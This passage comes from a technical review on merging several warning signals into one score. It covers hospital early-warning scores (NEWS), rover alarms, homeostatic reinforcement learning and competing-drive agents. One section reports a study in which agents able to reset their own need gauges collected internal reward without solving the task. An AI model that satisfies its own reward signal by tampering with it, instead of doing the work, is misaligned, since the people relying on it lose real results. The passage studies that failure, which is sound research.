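A sum that caps each term will hide how severe a single extreme reading is. Patients with a pulse of 140 and 180 both score 3 if they have no other abnormality. The group that designed NEWS worried about such patients, so it added a second trigger that also called for a doctor when any one vital sign scored 3. The group chose this rule by consensus, not from data.

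Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, compared total scores with single extreme readings, using 942,887 complete sets of observations from 45,678 stays at one hospital trust in Portsmouth, England. They looked for death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. To stop long stays from dominating, they drew one set at random from each stay, calculated the risks, and repeated this 10,000 times. During the study period, the hospital required staff to call for help only at a total of 6 or more, so a single extreme reading didn't automatically bring a doctor.

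| Total score | Does one vital sign score 3? | Odds of any of the three outcomes, relative to a total of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | either | 1.00 |
| 4 | yes | 0.54 |
| 4 | no | 0.41 |
| 3 | yes | 0.25 |
| 3 | no | 0.20 |

Patients with one extreme reading and nothing else had a quarter of the odds of patients with a total of 5, although the rule treated the two groups alike. Among patients with the same total, those with an extreme reading had somewhat higher odds, but the difference was smaller than the effect of one more point and wasn't statistically significant. The one clear exception was a temperature of 35 °C or below, which carried a higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total of 5.

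The second trigger also added many calls for few extra catches. With the total alone, staff would have called for a doctor 220 times a day and caught 2.99 of the day's bad outcomes, or 93.6% of them. With the second trigger added, they would have called 307 times and caught 3.08. The total alone therefore needs about 74 calls for each patient it catches, while each extra patient caught by adding the second trigger takes nearly a thousand more. The Royal College of Physicians cited this result in 2017 when it stopped treating a single 3 as equivalent to a total of 5. In *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), the College rates a single 3 as "low–medium" risk but still asks for an urgent response on the ward.

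Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, found a milder version of the same pattern among 511 frail patients (median age 85) in three Belgian hospitals. Their score follows the design of NEWS but uses different bands and adds pain. They counted urgent treatments as well as deaths and transfers, and looked only 12 hours ahead. A total score of 5 or more raised 459 alarms, half of them correct. Adding the single-reading trigger raised the number of alarms to 773 and lowered the correct share to a third. On a 24-bed ward over ten days, that means about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false, to find one more event. For NEWS in the same patients, adding the trigger works out at about 10 more alarms per extra event.

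Detecting each extra event took far fewer extra alarms in Belgium than in Portsmouth, mainly because urgent treatments are much more common than deaths or cardiac arrests. But in both places, an alarm from the single-reading trigger was much less likely to be useful than an alarm from the total. In Belgium, the total alone flagged only 36% of the readings that came before an event, and adding the trigger raised this to 40%.

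### Evidence for separate limits

The main counter-evidence comes from *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2020), which studied 1,586 patients in the two most urgent triage categories at an Oslo emergency department. The hospital already summoned a team when a patient crossed any one of a list of separate limits. Most of these limits were far more extreme than the readings that score 3 points on NEWS. For example, the list required more than 40 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 85%, whereas NEWS gives 3 points for 25 breaths or more, or for a saturation of 91% or less.

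They compared these limits with four possible NEWS thresholds using the area under the curve, which is the probability that a test ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't. Ties count as half, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Outcome | Separate limits | NEWS thresholds | Full NEWS scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.57 | 0.59 to 0.62 | 0.69 |
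| Admission to intensive care | 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Critical care in the emergency department | 0.69 | 0.67 to 0.69 | 0.76 |

The merged score was no better than the separate limits at predicting intensive care or critical care, at any threshold. It did better only for deaths, which can come weeks later and depend on much that happens after the emergency department. Engebretsen and colleagues suggest that many of their patients had trouble in a single organ. If so, this would be eclipsing in real patients, because trouble in one organ keeps the total low even when the patient needs immediate treatment.

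The comparison probably favours the separate limits a little, because meeting one of them sent a patient to the resuscitation team, where critical care was readily available. The last column shows that NEWS predicted all three outcomes better as a graded scale than as a yes-or-no trigger, because a threshold discards information. A robot that only checks whether its urgency score is above a threshold loses information in the same way, in addition to what it lost by merging the signals.

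I think these results are more consistent than they seem, because the triggers were set at different levels. In the Portsmouth and Belgian studies, the single-reading trigger fired at readings that are abnormal but fairly common, while the Oslo limits were mostly reserved for readings that are dangerous on their own.

### Why several mild readings can mean more than one extreme one

A sum of mild abnormalities works when all the readings are evidence of the same hidden problem. An infection, for instance, can raise the pulse, the temperature and the breathing rate a little before it raises any of them a lot. If $E$ is the event that the patient deteriorates, and the readings $x_i$ are independent once it is known whether $E$ will happen, Bayes' rule gives

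$$\frac{P(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(\text{not } E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \prod_i \frac{P(x_i \mid E)}{P(x_i \mid \text{not } E)}.$$

Each reading multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how much more common it is among patients who go on to deteriorate. Suppose 1% of patients deteriorate, a mild abnormality is three times as common among them, and a severe one is ten times as common. One severe reading raises the risk from 1% to about 9%. Four mild readings multiply the odds by $3^4 = 81$, which raises the risk to 45%. (The numbers are invented, and the other readings are treated as uninformative.)

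Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so adding points makes sense as a way to combine evidence if each point stands for roughly the same factor. In Portsmouth, Jarvis and colleagues found that the risk about doubled with each point from 3 to 5, so the condition held at least over that range. The argument is weaker when readings move together for reasons unrelated to $E$. If four vital signs all rise because the patient has just climbed the stairs, they count as one piece of evidence, like the drone cues that all depended on distance.

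Several abnormal readings together are also less likely to be a measurement error than a single one. A loose sensor can easily produce one absurd oxygen reading, but it is unlikely to produce a fast pulse and a fever as well. Baeyens and colleagues therefore recommend that nurses immediately measure all the vital signs again after a single extreme reading. A robot can do the same with its own signals very easily.

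The last reason gives merged scores less support. Jarvis and colleagues point out that doctors find it easier to recognise and treat one obviously failing organ than several subtle problems. Staff in Portsmouth could call for help whenever they were worried, and a single alarming reading may have worried them more than several mildly abnormal ones. If they treated those patients early, that treatment explains some of the low risk in the table. The study had no data on treatment, so we can't tell how much. A single extreme reading could mean more danger than these figures suggest for a robot with nobody nearby to notice it.

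### What carries over to a rover?

The rover's four alarms mostly measure separate ways of failing, whereas a patient's vital signs are largely symptoms. A battery at 65% isn't evidence that anything is about to go wrong, even when the coolant is also at 65%. If the causes of loss are independent, which state is more dangerous depends on how steeply the chance of losing the rover rises with each alarm. If that chance were proportional to the alarm, with the same factor for all four, state D would be slightly more dangerous than state C, as the sum implies. If it were the fourth power of the alarm, the rover would have a 66% chance of being lost in state C and a 6% chance in state D. Batteries and cliffs look much more like the fourth-power case, since very little happens until the margin is almost gone.

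The hospital argument does apply to the readings that feed into a single alarm. Slightly higher motor current, a slightly warm wheel hub and slightly more slip could all come from one failing bearing, long before any of them is alarming alone, so a designer has good reason to add them up in the damage alarm. The jolting, slow progress and laser noise in Ramesh and colleagues' robot health score are also closer to symptoms than to supplies running out, which may be part of why their merged score tracked overall trouble fairly well. Alarms can also interact. A rover that is low on charge and has weak wheels may be unable to reach the sun, although either problem alone would be manageable. That is a reason to look at both alarms together, but a sum doesn't include the added danger of having both problems at once.

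Getting enough data is a bigger obstacle. The designers of NEWS could compare it with 33 other scores on 198,755 sets of observations. (Most of those were merged scores too, so the comparison is little evidence about merging itself, but the Royal College of Physicians also cites systematic reviews in which merged scores outperformed single-reading systems.) The Belgian study recorded only 31 deaths, transfers to intensive care and moves to palliative care in total, too few to show whether the new score predicted them better than NEWS did. A fleet of warehouse robots might produce enough failures to fit a score, but a planetary rover won't.

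Even points fitted to plenty of data may not suit a different body. The Royal College advises against using NEWS for children or during pregnancy, warns that it may be unreliable after a spinal cord injury, and gives some patients with chronic lung disease a separate oxygen scale. Baeyens and colleagues changed the bands for frail older patients and added pain, which raised the area under the curve from 0.73 to 0.80. Robots differ from one another much more than patients do, so points fitted to one design could easily be wrong for another.

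False alarms also have different consequences for the rover. In a hospital, each one takes a doctor away from another patient, and staff who hear too many begin to ignore them. For the rover, 14 stops to prevent one fall are well worth it if each stop takes a minute to check a reading, but they might not be if each alarm means abandoning a week's drilling and driving back to the depot. The rover can also have much less time to react. Ward staff usually take readings hours apart and look for trouble within a day, while the rover's safety alarm can go from 0 to 1 in a few seconds, so the rover can't wait for other alarms to confirm a drop.

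Some index builders kept comparable dangers out of the sum. Horton's 1965 water index, as Kachroud and colleagues describe it, gave no rating to water containing substances harmful to people or wildlife, however good the other measurements were. Jarvis and colleagues suggest a more flexible version for hospitals, which keeps the total but adds a limit for each vital sign, set where that reading alone carries about the same risk as a total of 5. The rover's designer could do the same. If an urgency score of 0.5 triggers a retreat, each alarm should also trigger one at the level where that alarm alone indicates as much danger as a typical state that scores 0.5. That level might be 0.6 for the safety alarm, and coolant may have no such level, because running out of it doesn't destroy the rover.

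## How do homeostatic agents turn several needs into one drive?

The aggregation rules so far score each state, but a learning agent needs a reward for each action. One well-developed way to derive that reward from several needs comes from the psychology of hunger and thirst. Homeostatic agents use this method to learn to keep internal variables, such as charge and temperature, near their set points, the values where they should stay.

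### From hunger to a formula

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that two concepts, drive and drive reduction, dominated research on reward from about 1900 to the 1970s. Drive was an unpleasant state, such as hunger, that pushed an animal to act, and drive reduction was the relief that rewarded it for acting. Clark Hull published the most influential drive theory in 1943. As *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* outlines, his theory has several sources feeding one general drive, which multiplies a habit's strength to give the response's strength. Under this formula, thirst should strengthen even a habit that an animal learned while hungry.

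Some behaviour didn't fit. Animals eat and drink before they run short, and people work for money although money itself satisfies no bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, dealt with these problems by making the fall in drive the reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm. If $h_{i,t}$ is the value of internal variable $i$ at step $t$ and $h_i^*$ is its set point, the drive is

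$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\Big)^{1/m}.$$

The agent takes each variable's deviation from its set point, raises it to the power $n$, adds the results and takes the $m$-th root. When $n$ and $m$ are equal, this is the power formula from the previous section, and $n = m = 2$ gives the Euclidean norm. (The 2014 paper gives $m = n = 1$ for that case by mistake.) The reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls:

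$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1}).$$

Each of the rover's alarms has a set point of 0, so its value is already a deviation. The examples below count deviations in tenths to keep the numbers readable, so a battery alarm of 0.3 is a deviation of 3.

Unlike Hull's theory, the learning algorithm explains why money motivates people, because it passes value back from relief to whatever predicts that relief. It also explains why animals prepare for a disturbance before it happens. Ethanol cools rats, but when experimenters gave a cue before each daily injection, the drop in body temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early reduced its total deviation from its target temperature. For the same reason, a homeostatic rover could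 learn to charge fully before a dust storm.

### Why the reward needs discounting

An agent that discounts multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. Writing $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$, the total reward over $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\big(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\big) - \gamma^{T-1}D_T.$$

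Each drive between the first and the last appears twice on the left, once with a plus sign and once, a step earlier, with a minus sign. The earlier term is discounted less, so adding the two leaves a fraction $1-\gamma$ of it as a penalty. Keramati and Gutkin consider paths that end at the set point, where $D_T = 0$. The starting drive $D_0$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy that collects the most discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations.

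Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the penalty disappears and the total is $D_0 - D_T$, whatever happened in between. Suppose the rover tracks only its battery, and the drive is the square of the battery's deviation. A careful rover recharges in stages, so the deviation goes 3, 2, 1, 0. A reckless one drills until the alarm reaches 0.9 and then recharges all at once, so the deviation goes 3, 6, 9, 0. Without discounting, both earn 9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the careful rover earns 8.51 and the reckless one earns −1.89.

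The proof holds for any $\gamma$ below 1, but the penalty shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the two rovers get total rewards of 8.995 and 8.883, so an extra reward of 0.12 for drilling the rock is enough to make the reckless path better. Keramati and Gutkin add that their results hold for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $1/(1+t)$. Under hyperbolic discounting, the agent is still penalized for every deviation, but the weights on the two sides no longer match, so the exact equivalence requires exponential discounting.

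A designer can avoid this dependence on $\gamma$ by penalising the drive itself at every step. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) does roughly this. It merges variables such as energy, motor strain and heat into one homeostatic penalty, multiplies it by a factor $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the task reward. The "well-being" value in Moerland and colleagues' survey works similarly. A rover trained this way loses reward for each hour it spends near failure, even without discounting.

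The last term of the equation matters when a run ends in failure. It equals the penalty for staying at drive $D_T$ forever, so the formula gives the same score to a rover that is lost with a flat battery and one that continues indefinitely with a flat battery. If losing the rover is worse, the designer has to add a separate penalty.

The original 2014 model also left out the steady growth of needs. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent in that model could reach its set point once and never act again. In the 2021 model, the internal state changes even when the agent does nothing, just as a parked rover's battery drains. The equivalence between reward and stability still holds with this change.

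### How the exponents set the trade-offs

Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$, so with a single need, the drive is the deviation raised to a power $n/m$ greater than 1. The same meal is therefore worth more to a hungrier animal. The agent also avoids gambles. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, a guaranteed deviation of 3 gives a drive of 9, while an even chance of 1 or 5 gives an average drive of 13.

When an agent has several needs, each one reduces the reward for relieving the others. The table shows the rover's reward for cutting its battery deviation from 3 to 2 at three levels of damage.

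| Damage deviation | $n=4$, $m=2$ | Euclidean norm ($n=m=2$) | Sum of squares ($n=2$, $m=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.53 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 5 |

The root causes this suppression. If $x_i$ is the deviation of variable $i$, a small change in it alters the drive at the rate

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i} = \frac{n}{m}\,x_i^{\,n-1}\Big(\sum_k x_k^n\Big)^{\frac{1}{m}-1}.$$

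When $m$ is above 1, the exponent on the bracket is negative, so any other need that grows makes relief of this one worth less. At $m = 1$ the bracket drops out, and below 1 the effect would reverse. (The 2014 paper prints the inequality for suppression with the wrong sign. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the right one.)

The exponent $m$, however, does not affect which need the rover should relieve first. Dividing the rates for two needs cancels the bracket and leaves $(x_i/x_j)^{n-1}$. If the battery deviation is 6 and the supplies deviation is 3, a small improvement in the battery is worth eight times as much as the same improvement in supplies with $n = 4$, and twice as much with $n = 2$. Taking the root, like squaring a score, makes no difference in a trigger. It does matter in a reward, where the agent weighs relief against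 delay, risk and its task rewards.

### Is suppression sensible prioritising?

Keramati and Gutkin illustrate suppression with an everyday example: nobody plays chess on an empty stomach. For a machine, the best argument for suppression is based on survival. If other dangers will destroy the rover with probability $q$, and the risks are independent, making the battery safer is worth only $1-q$ times what it would otherwise be worth. Some suppression is therefore correct, but the formula can easily produce too much. In the table, a damage alarm of 0.4 cuts the value of charging by 63%, which would be right if that damage had a 63% chance of destroying the rover. But at 0.4 the rover has lost a fifth of its driving force and can still climb.

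Suppression becomes dangerous when the agent also earns rewards from a task. Suppose a rock sample is worth 10, but reaching it takes the rover from 4 metres to 2 metres from a drop. With $n = 4$, $m = 2$ and no other alarm, the move raises the drive by 32, so the rover stays away. If the battery alarm is at 0.9, the same move raises the drive by only 7.5, so the rover goes for the rock, even though the rock doesn't help the battery and the drop is just as dangerous. Permanent damage has a similar effect, because the damage alarm never comes down and a badly damaged rover would undervalue charging relative to drilling for the rest of its mission.

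Animal experiments give suppression mixed support. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) put a receptive female into the cages of male mice. Hungrier males spent less time mating when food was available, but hunger made little difference when there was no food. A plain sum of squares can explain both results, because a hungry mouse gains more from eating than from mating if it has the choice. If hunger also lowered the value of mating itself, hungry males might mate less even without food. The experiment can't rule this out, though, because mating could lose value and still be the best activity available.

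Other experiments come closer to measuring value directly. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026), activating hunger neurons in mice increased the dopamine response to food and reduced the response to cocaine. The response to a plastic tube also seemed to fall, but not significantly. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* (Phua, Tan and colleagues, 2021), activating pain-responsive neurons made mice eat less and reduced their willingness to work for food. This is the nearest parallel to damage suppressing the value of charge. But both experiments stimulated neurons artificially, and cocaine doesn't satisfy a need with a set point.

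Thirst and hunger are a less convincing case. *Fluid Restriction Decreases Solid Food Consumption Post-Exercise* notes that dehydrated rodents eat less in proportion to their dehydration, while the human evidence is inconsistent. But dry food makes an animal thirstier, so a thirsty animal that eats less may be avoiding more thirst. A formula that treats the needs as separate variables can produce the same behaviour without accounting for this effect of food on thirst.

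Hunger can also reduce fear, which helps an animal that must leave its shelter to find food. *Neuropeptides at the crossroad of fear and hunger* warns that reducing fear indiscriminately would be an unacceptable risk. The rover faces the same risk at the drop. A low battery justifies going near the edge to reach sunlight, but the root lowers the penalty for going there for any purpose. Setting $m = 1$ removes the problem and still makes each need more pressing as it grows, so it looks like the safer default for a machine with a separate task reward.

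Neither choice of $m$ explains how mice divide their time between two needs. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023), Richman, Ticea and colleagues gave hungry and thirsty mice repeated choices between food and water from two equally accessible spouts. The mice chose one reward many times in a row and then switched at unpredictable moments, whereas an agent that always relieved the larger need would alternate once the two were equal. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time, and that choice predicted the next one better than the needs did. Such persistence could help a robot, since the delivery rover of Chiu and colleagues got stuck because it switched too readily.

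### An agent that can reset its own needs

All of this assumes that the drive falls only when the agent's condition improves. Keramati and Gutkin point out that animals estimate the benefit of food from its taste and smell, which could explain why food delivered straight into a vein isn't rewarding but calorie-free saccharin is. A robot's reward likewise depends on its gauges, so a robot that can reset a gauge can get reward without improving its condition.

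In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested what happens when an agent has such an option. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent in a small grid world has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need runs from 0 to 1, starts at 0.5 and grows at every step. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object lowers the need to grasp by up to 1, and changing the state of a door does the same for the need to open. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and one need doesn't suppress another. The agent learns from the task reward plus the fall in drive, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

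Metoyer then turned an otherwise useless action into one that sets all three needs to 0. Agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, they learned to solve it in 20 of 20 runs without the action and 0 of 20 with it.

The reward doesn't seem to be at fault, because the algebra above shows that the agent can't accumulate reward by pressing the reset repeatedly. As its needs grow between two presses, it loses about as much reward as it gains from the next press. Over a whole run, no policy can get more reward from its needs than the starting drive of 0.75. An agent that doesn't solve the task gets no task reward, so its total reward can't exceed 0.75 either.

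Metoyer compared this cap with the returns from solving the task on 200 layouts of each grid world. In every setting and on every layout, at least one path to the solution earned more than 0.75. In the settings with the reset, the best solving path that Metoyer checked used the reset once or twice before solving the task, and earned at least 1.46. The reward therefore favoured solving, and Metoyer concludes that the fault lay with the learner rather than the reward. A learning algorithm can still abandon the task after a cap on the reward has removed the incentive to do so.

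The agents didn't press the reset button obsessively either. Their choices stayed close to random, and when needs grew more slowly, they pressed it less often than chance. In DoorKey they usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17% of episodes. In replays, the trained agents kept their needs low throughout and collected 93 to 96% of the cap.

Penalizing the reset fixed the problem. The table shows the results for DoorKey with slowly growing needs. Each row covers 20 runs.

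| What the agent learned from | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task reward and drive, no reset action | 20 |
| Task reward and drive, free reset | 1 |
| The same, at a price of 0.01 per reset | 3 |
| The same, at a price of 0.1 | 20 |
| The same, at a price of 1 | 20 |

The drive reward helped a great deal when the agent could lower its drive only by acting on the world, but when the agent could use a reset without a penalty, the drive reward was worse than none. Before the experiment, Metoyer predicted that a penalty of 0.1 for using the reset would be too low and that only about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the reset at a penalty of about 0.011. The agents' behaviour changed somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, but Metoyer tested no penalties in between.

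The reason the agents failed is less certain. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which is enough to collect most of the cap. The agent then mainly learns from the reward when to press, and frequent small amounts of relief may outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal. Most agents did reach the goal early in training, typically by chance, but didn't learn to repeat it. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it. The experiments also covered only two small grid worlds and almost always used the same PPO settings, so another learning algorithm, or more exploration, might give a different result. Even so, designers need more than a proof that the best policy behaves well, because the agent may never learn that policy.

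Agents without a reset action failed in another way when the needs grew quickly. In DoorKey, when needs could rise from 0 to 1 in 20 steps, agents in nine of ten runs kept trying to pick up and drop things, which lowered the need to grasp. That need averaged between 0.10 and 0.33, while the need to explore stayed above 0.9 and the need to open stayed at its maximum.

Agents that attended to one need and neglected the other two received a drive reward between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. That was better than the −2.25 they would have received by letting all three needs reach 1, but far below the reward for solving the task. The sum of squares can't have suppressed the two neglected needs, so Metoyer treats this too as a failure of learning. No agent kept up the behavior in KeyCorridor, and it disappeared in DoorKey when Metoyer turned off a common step that rescales the learning signal within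 each batch. The agents could observe all three needs separately but learned from one number, and Metoyer didn't test whether learning about each need separately would have helped.

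## Does an agent do better when it keeps its needs apart?

Metoyer trained an agent on one merged number. A designer can instead keep the needs separate until the agent chooses an action. The agent still has to combine them at some point, because the rover has only one body. The designs below differ mainly in how late they do this.

### Priorities that change with experience

The smallest departure from a fixed sum is to let the weights change. Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, represent a robot's goals as a set of drives on comparable scales, with priorities that adapt during the robot's lifetime. In the summary by Moerland and colleagues, the weight on need $i$ at step $t$ is a nonlinear function of the need's current level $h$ and an adjustable priority $\rho$:

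$$\theta_{i,t} = f(h_{i,t}, \rho_{i,t}).$$

Because the weight depends on the level, the last metre before a drop can count for more than the first. Raising the alarm to a power can do the same, but it doesn't let the robot give higher priority to resources that turn out to be hard to get, as an adjustable priority does. If the rover can recharge on a sunny slope ten minutes away but the depot with its coolant is a day away, it should start to act on its coolant alarm much earlier than on its battery alarm. It can work this out without the designer knowing the distances in advance.

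Changing priorities make the drive-reduction reward harder to define. Suppose the supplies alarm is at 0.5 and its weight falls from 2 to 1 because the rover has found a nearer depot. The weighted drive falls by 0.5, so the rover is rewarded without gaining any coolant. That may be fair, since the rover is safer, but it would get the same reward if it had misjudged the distance. If the designer instead holds the weights fixed within each step, the rover can gain reward by going through a cycle. It loses 0.5 by using coolant while the weight is 1, then gains 1 by refilling while the weight is 2.

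The designer also has to decide what the agent observes. Moerland and colleagues describe two options from Konidaris and Barto's work. The agent can observe every internal variable and learn one general set of action values, or observe only which drive is dominant and learn separate values for each drive. With ten levels per alarm, the rover's four alarms have 10,000 combinations, but only four alarms could be the dominant one. The rover learns much faster with the second option, but if it knows only that its battery alarm is dominant, it can't tell whether a detour past the depot is worthwhile.

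### Sharper sensing for the most urgent need

An agent can also keep its needs separate and shift its sensing between them. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated forager. The forager uses active inference, which means it keeps probabilistic beliefs about its body and surroundings and favours plans that it expects to lead to preferred observations, such as a full stomach.

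The forager lives on a 6 × 6 grid with two food tiles and two water tiles. It needs food and water, and its reserves of each start full and drop by one level per step. It dies if either runs out. A third need, to breathe, worsens on water tiles but can't kill it. A fourth internal channel carries no information about any need. Each reading is correct with probability $\kappa$, and otherwise shows one of the five wrong levels at random. The four probabilities can add up to at most 2.6, so better readings on one channel mean worse readings on the others.

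With even sensing, every channel is correct 65% of the time. The attentive agent estimates which need is most urgent, then raises that channel's accuracy to 90% and lowers the other three to about 57%. Over 11 layouts, with 32 runs of 100 episodes on each, the agent survived all 60 steps in 19.9% of episodes with even sensing and 41.4% with attention. A third agent, which sharpened the *least* urgent channel by the same amount, did worse than even sensing (95% interval for survival: 10.8% to 18.1%), so uneven sensing doesn't help by itself. Even a planner that knew the true workings of the environment survived only about 66% of the time.

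The doubling depends on which layouts go into the average. No agent survived on the layouts with the most distant food or water, and the agent with even sensing never survived on those of medium distance. The gap of 21.5 percentage points is easier to interpret than the ratio. Grimbly and colleagues left out one layout where the agent with even sensing failed for unusual reasons, but including it would have increased the ratio slightly, to 0.378 against 0.174.

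Switching attention between needs helped only in some conditions. On easy layouts, where hunger usually dominated, an agent that always sharpened its hunger reading did as well as one that chose which reading to sharpen at each step, and both scored 0.83. When hunger and thirst took turns as the more urgent need, choosing at each step was better by 23.5 points. It was also better when the agents started with a rigid model of what their readings meant, which new observations could hardly change. Those that chose at each step scored about 0.90, compared with 0.65 for those that always sharpened the same reading.

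Much of the gain comes from planning rather than better information. When Grimbly and colleagues used the sharper sensor model to update the agent's beliefs but not to plan, about half the benefit disappeared. When they used it only to plan, the agent survived at least as well as the full version on easy layouts, although the sample was smaller.

The planner's formula suggests why. It adds up, over the channels, how well each plan's expected readings match the preferred ones. An unreliable sensor blurs those expected readings, which makes good and bad plans look more alike. With six levels, the blur multiplies the difference between two plans on a given need by

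$$\kappa - \frac{1-\kappa}{5}.$$

This factor is 0.58 for every need under even sensing. In the attentive agent it is 0.88 for the most urgent need and 0.48 for each of the others, so the most urgent need counts about 1.8 times as much as any other when the agent compares plans. Sharpening a reading therefore also works as a weight that changes with need, much like Konidaris and Barto's. (The calculation ignores the adjustments that the agent makes to its sensor model as it learns.)

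The attentive agent still uses an urgency score. It expresses each need as a fraction of its full range and picks the largest, which is the maximum rule on a common scale from 0 to 1. For the example in the first section, the rover's maximum rule would return 0.75, while this agent's rule would return "battery". The experiment shows that it is useful to keep track of which need is largest, but it gives no reason to stop ranking needs on one scale. The agent with even sensing also kept its needs apart, so the experiment doesn't compare merged needs with separate ones.

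### Sharper sensing or stronger preferences?

*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, October 2026), from the same group, separates two ways an agent can respond to an urgent need. The agent can sense the need more precisely, or it can more strongly prefer whatever relieves it. An agent of the second kind values water more as its estimated thirst grows. If hunger or thirst becomes critical, it puts a large penalty on every tile except the one that relieves that need.

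This version of the grid is more dangerous. It has one food tile and one water tile, and lack of oxygen can now kill the agent. The agent drinks underwater, where its oxygen falls by two levels per step, so relieving its thirst puts it at risk of running out of oxygen. Survival here means the share of a 120-step episode that the agent completed, so the figures aren't comparable with those from August.

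| Agent | Share of episode survived | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Even sensing, fixed preferences | 0.56 | – |
| Sharper sensing of the most urgent need | 0.83 | +0.12 to +0.44 |
| Preferences that follow need | 0.67 | −0.06 to +0.27 |
| Both | 0.94 | +0.18 to +0.56 |

The results for preferences alone are compatible with either a benefit or a small loss. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to preferences, because the agent can direct its sensing to oxygen but has no oxygen tile to prefer, so it can protect its breathing only by staying out of the water.

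Changing preferences alone raised survival by 0.36 on the five of the original 11 layouts where the baseline agent did worst, but lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. Grimbly and colleagues suspected that strong preferences commit an agent too heavily to one need, which helps an agent that is failing but harms one that is coping. They noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so they tested it on 72 more layouts with the analysis fixed in advance. They predicted that changing preferences would improve survival on the 24 hardest layouts, averaged over agents with and without sharper sensing.

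No such benefit appeared on the hardest layouts, where the estimated effect was −0.008, with an interval from −0.025 to +0.016. The largest gain, 0.19, came on the easiest layouts, the opposite of what the original pattern suggested. However, the difficulty ranking was weak because the baseline agent had the same preliminary score of 0.083, about 10 steps out of 120, on 51 of the 72 layouts. The ranking therefore relied heavily on tie-breakers such as distance. It is also possible that neither method can help an agent that dies after ten steps.

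Both methods raised average survival across all 72 layouts. Preferences added 0.08, and the interval for the gain from sharper sensing was 0.076 to 0.147. Combining the two methods raised survival by more than the sum of their separate gains, whereas in the original experiment the gains were additive.

A further test supports the idea that sharpening works partly as a weight. Grimbly and colleagues left the actual readings at 65% reliability and changed only the reliability that the agent assumed. This still raised survival by 0.33 on six of the original layouts. A robot could therefore get some of the benefit without better sensors, but it would be wrong about how reliable its sensors are.

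Strong preferences kept the most endangered need farther from its lethal limit, by 5% of its range on average, while sharper sensing had no clear effect on that margin. The agent with strong preferences also experienced fewer levels of need. In a longer training run, its model of its own body was slightly more accurate for the levels it had visited but less accurate over the whole range. A rover that never lets its charge fall below half similarly learns little about how its battery gauge behaves near empty.

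In the October task, a common scale can also lead the agent to select the wrong need. At half its range, hunger is five steps from killing the agent, while oxygen at half its range runs out within two steps underwater. The rule that picks the most urgent need scores them equally because the scale doesn't account for the time left. Keeping a record of which need was selected doesn't correct that error.

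### Drives that inhibit each other

Needs can also compete directly, with no rule that picks the winner. *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (Rosado, Amil and colleagues, 2022) gives each of two needs its own simulated population of neurons. The farther a need is from its set point, the more strongly it excites its population. Each population also excites itself and inhibits the other, so a small difference in activity grows until one population dominates and steers the agent. The designer has to choose how strong the competition is.

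In the main test, the agent had to keep itself warm and hydrated while the warm part of its arena shrank towards one edge. Over 50 runs, it followed the retreating warm area closely and didn't neglect either need, although both became harder to satisfy as the resources moved apart. The self-excitation that helps a drive win also keeps it active after its need has been met. When Rosado and colleagues briefly inhibited both populations after each success, so that the competition started afresh, the agent's internal states were closer to their set points and more stable.

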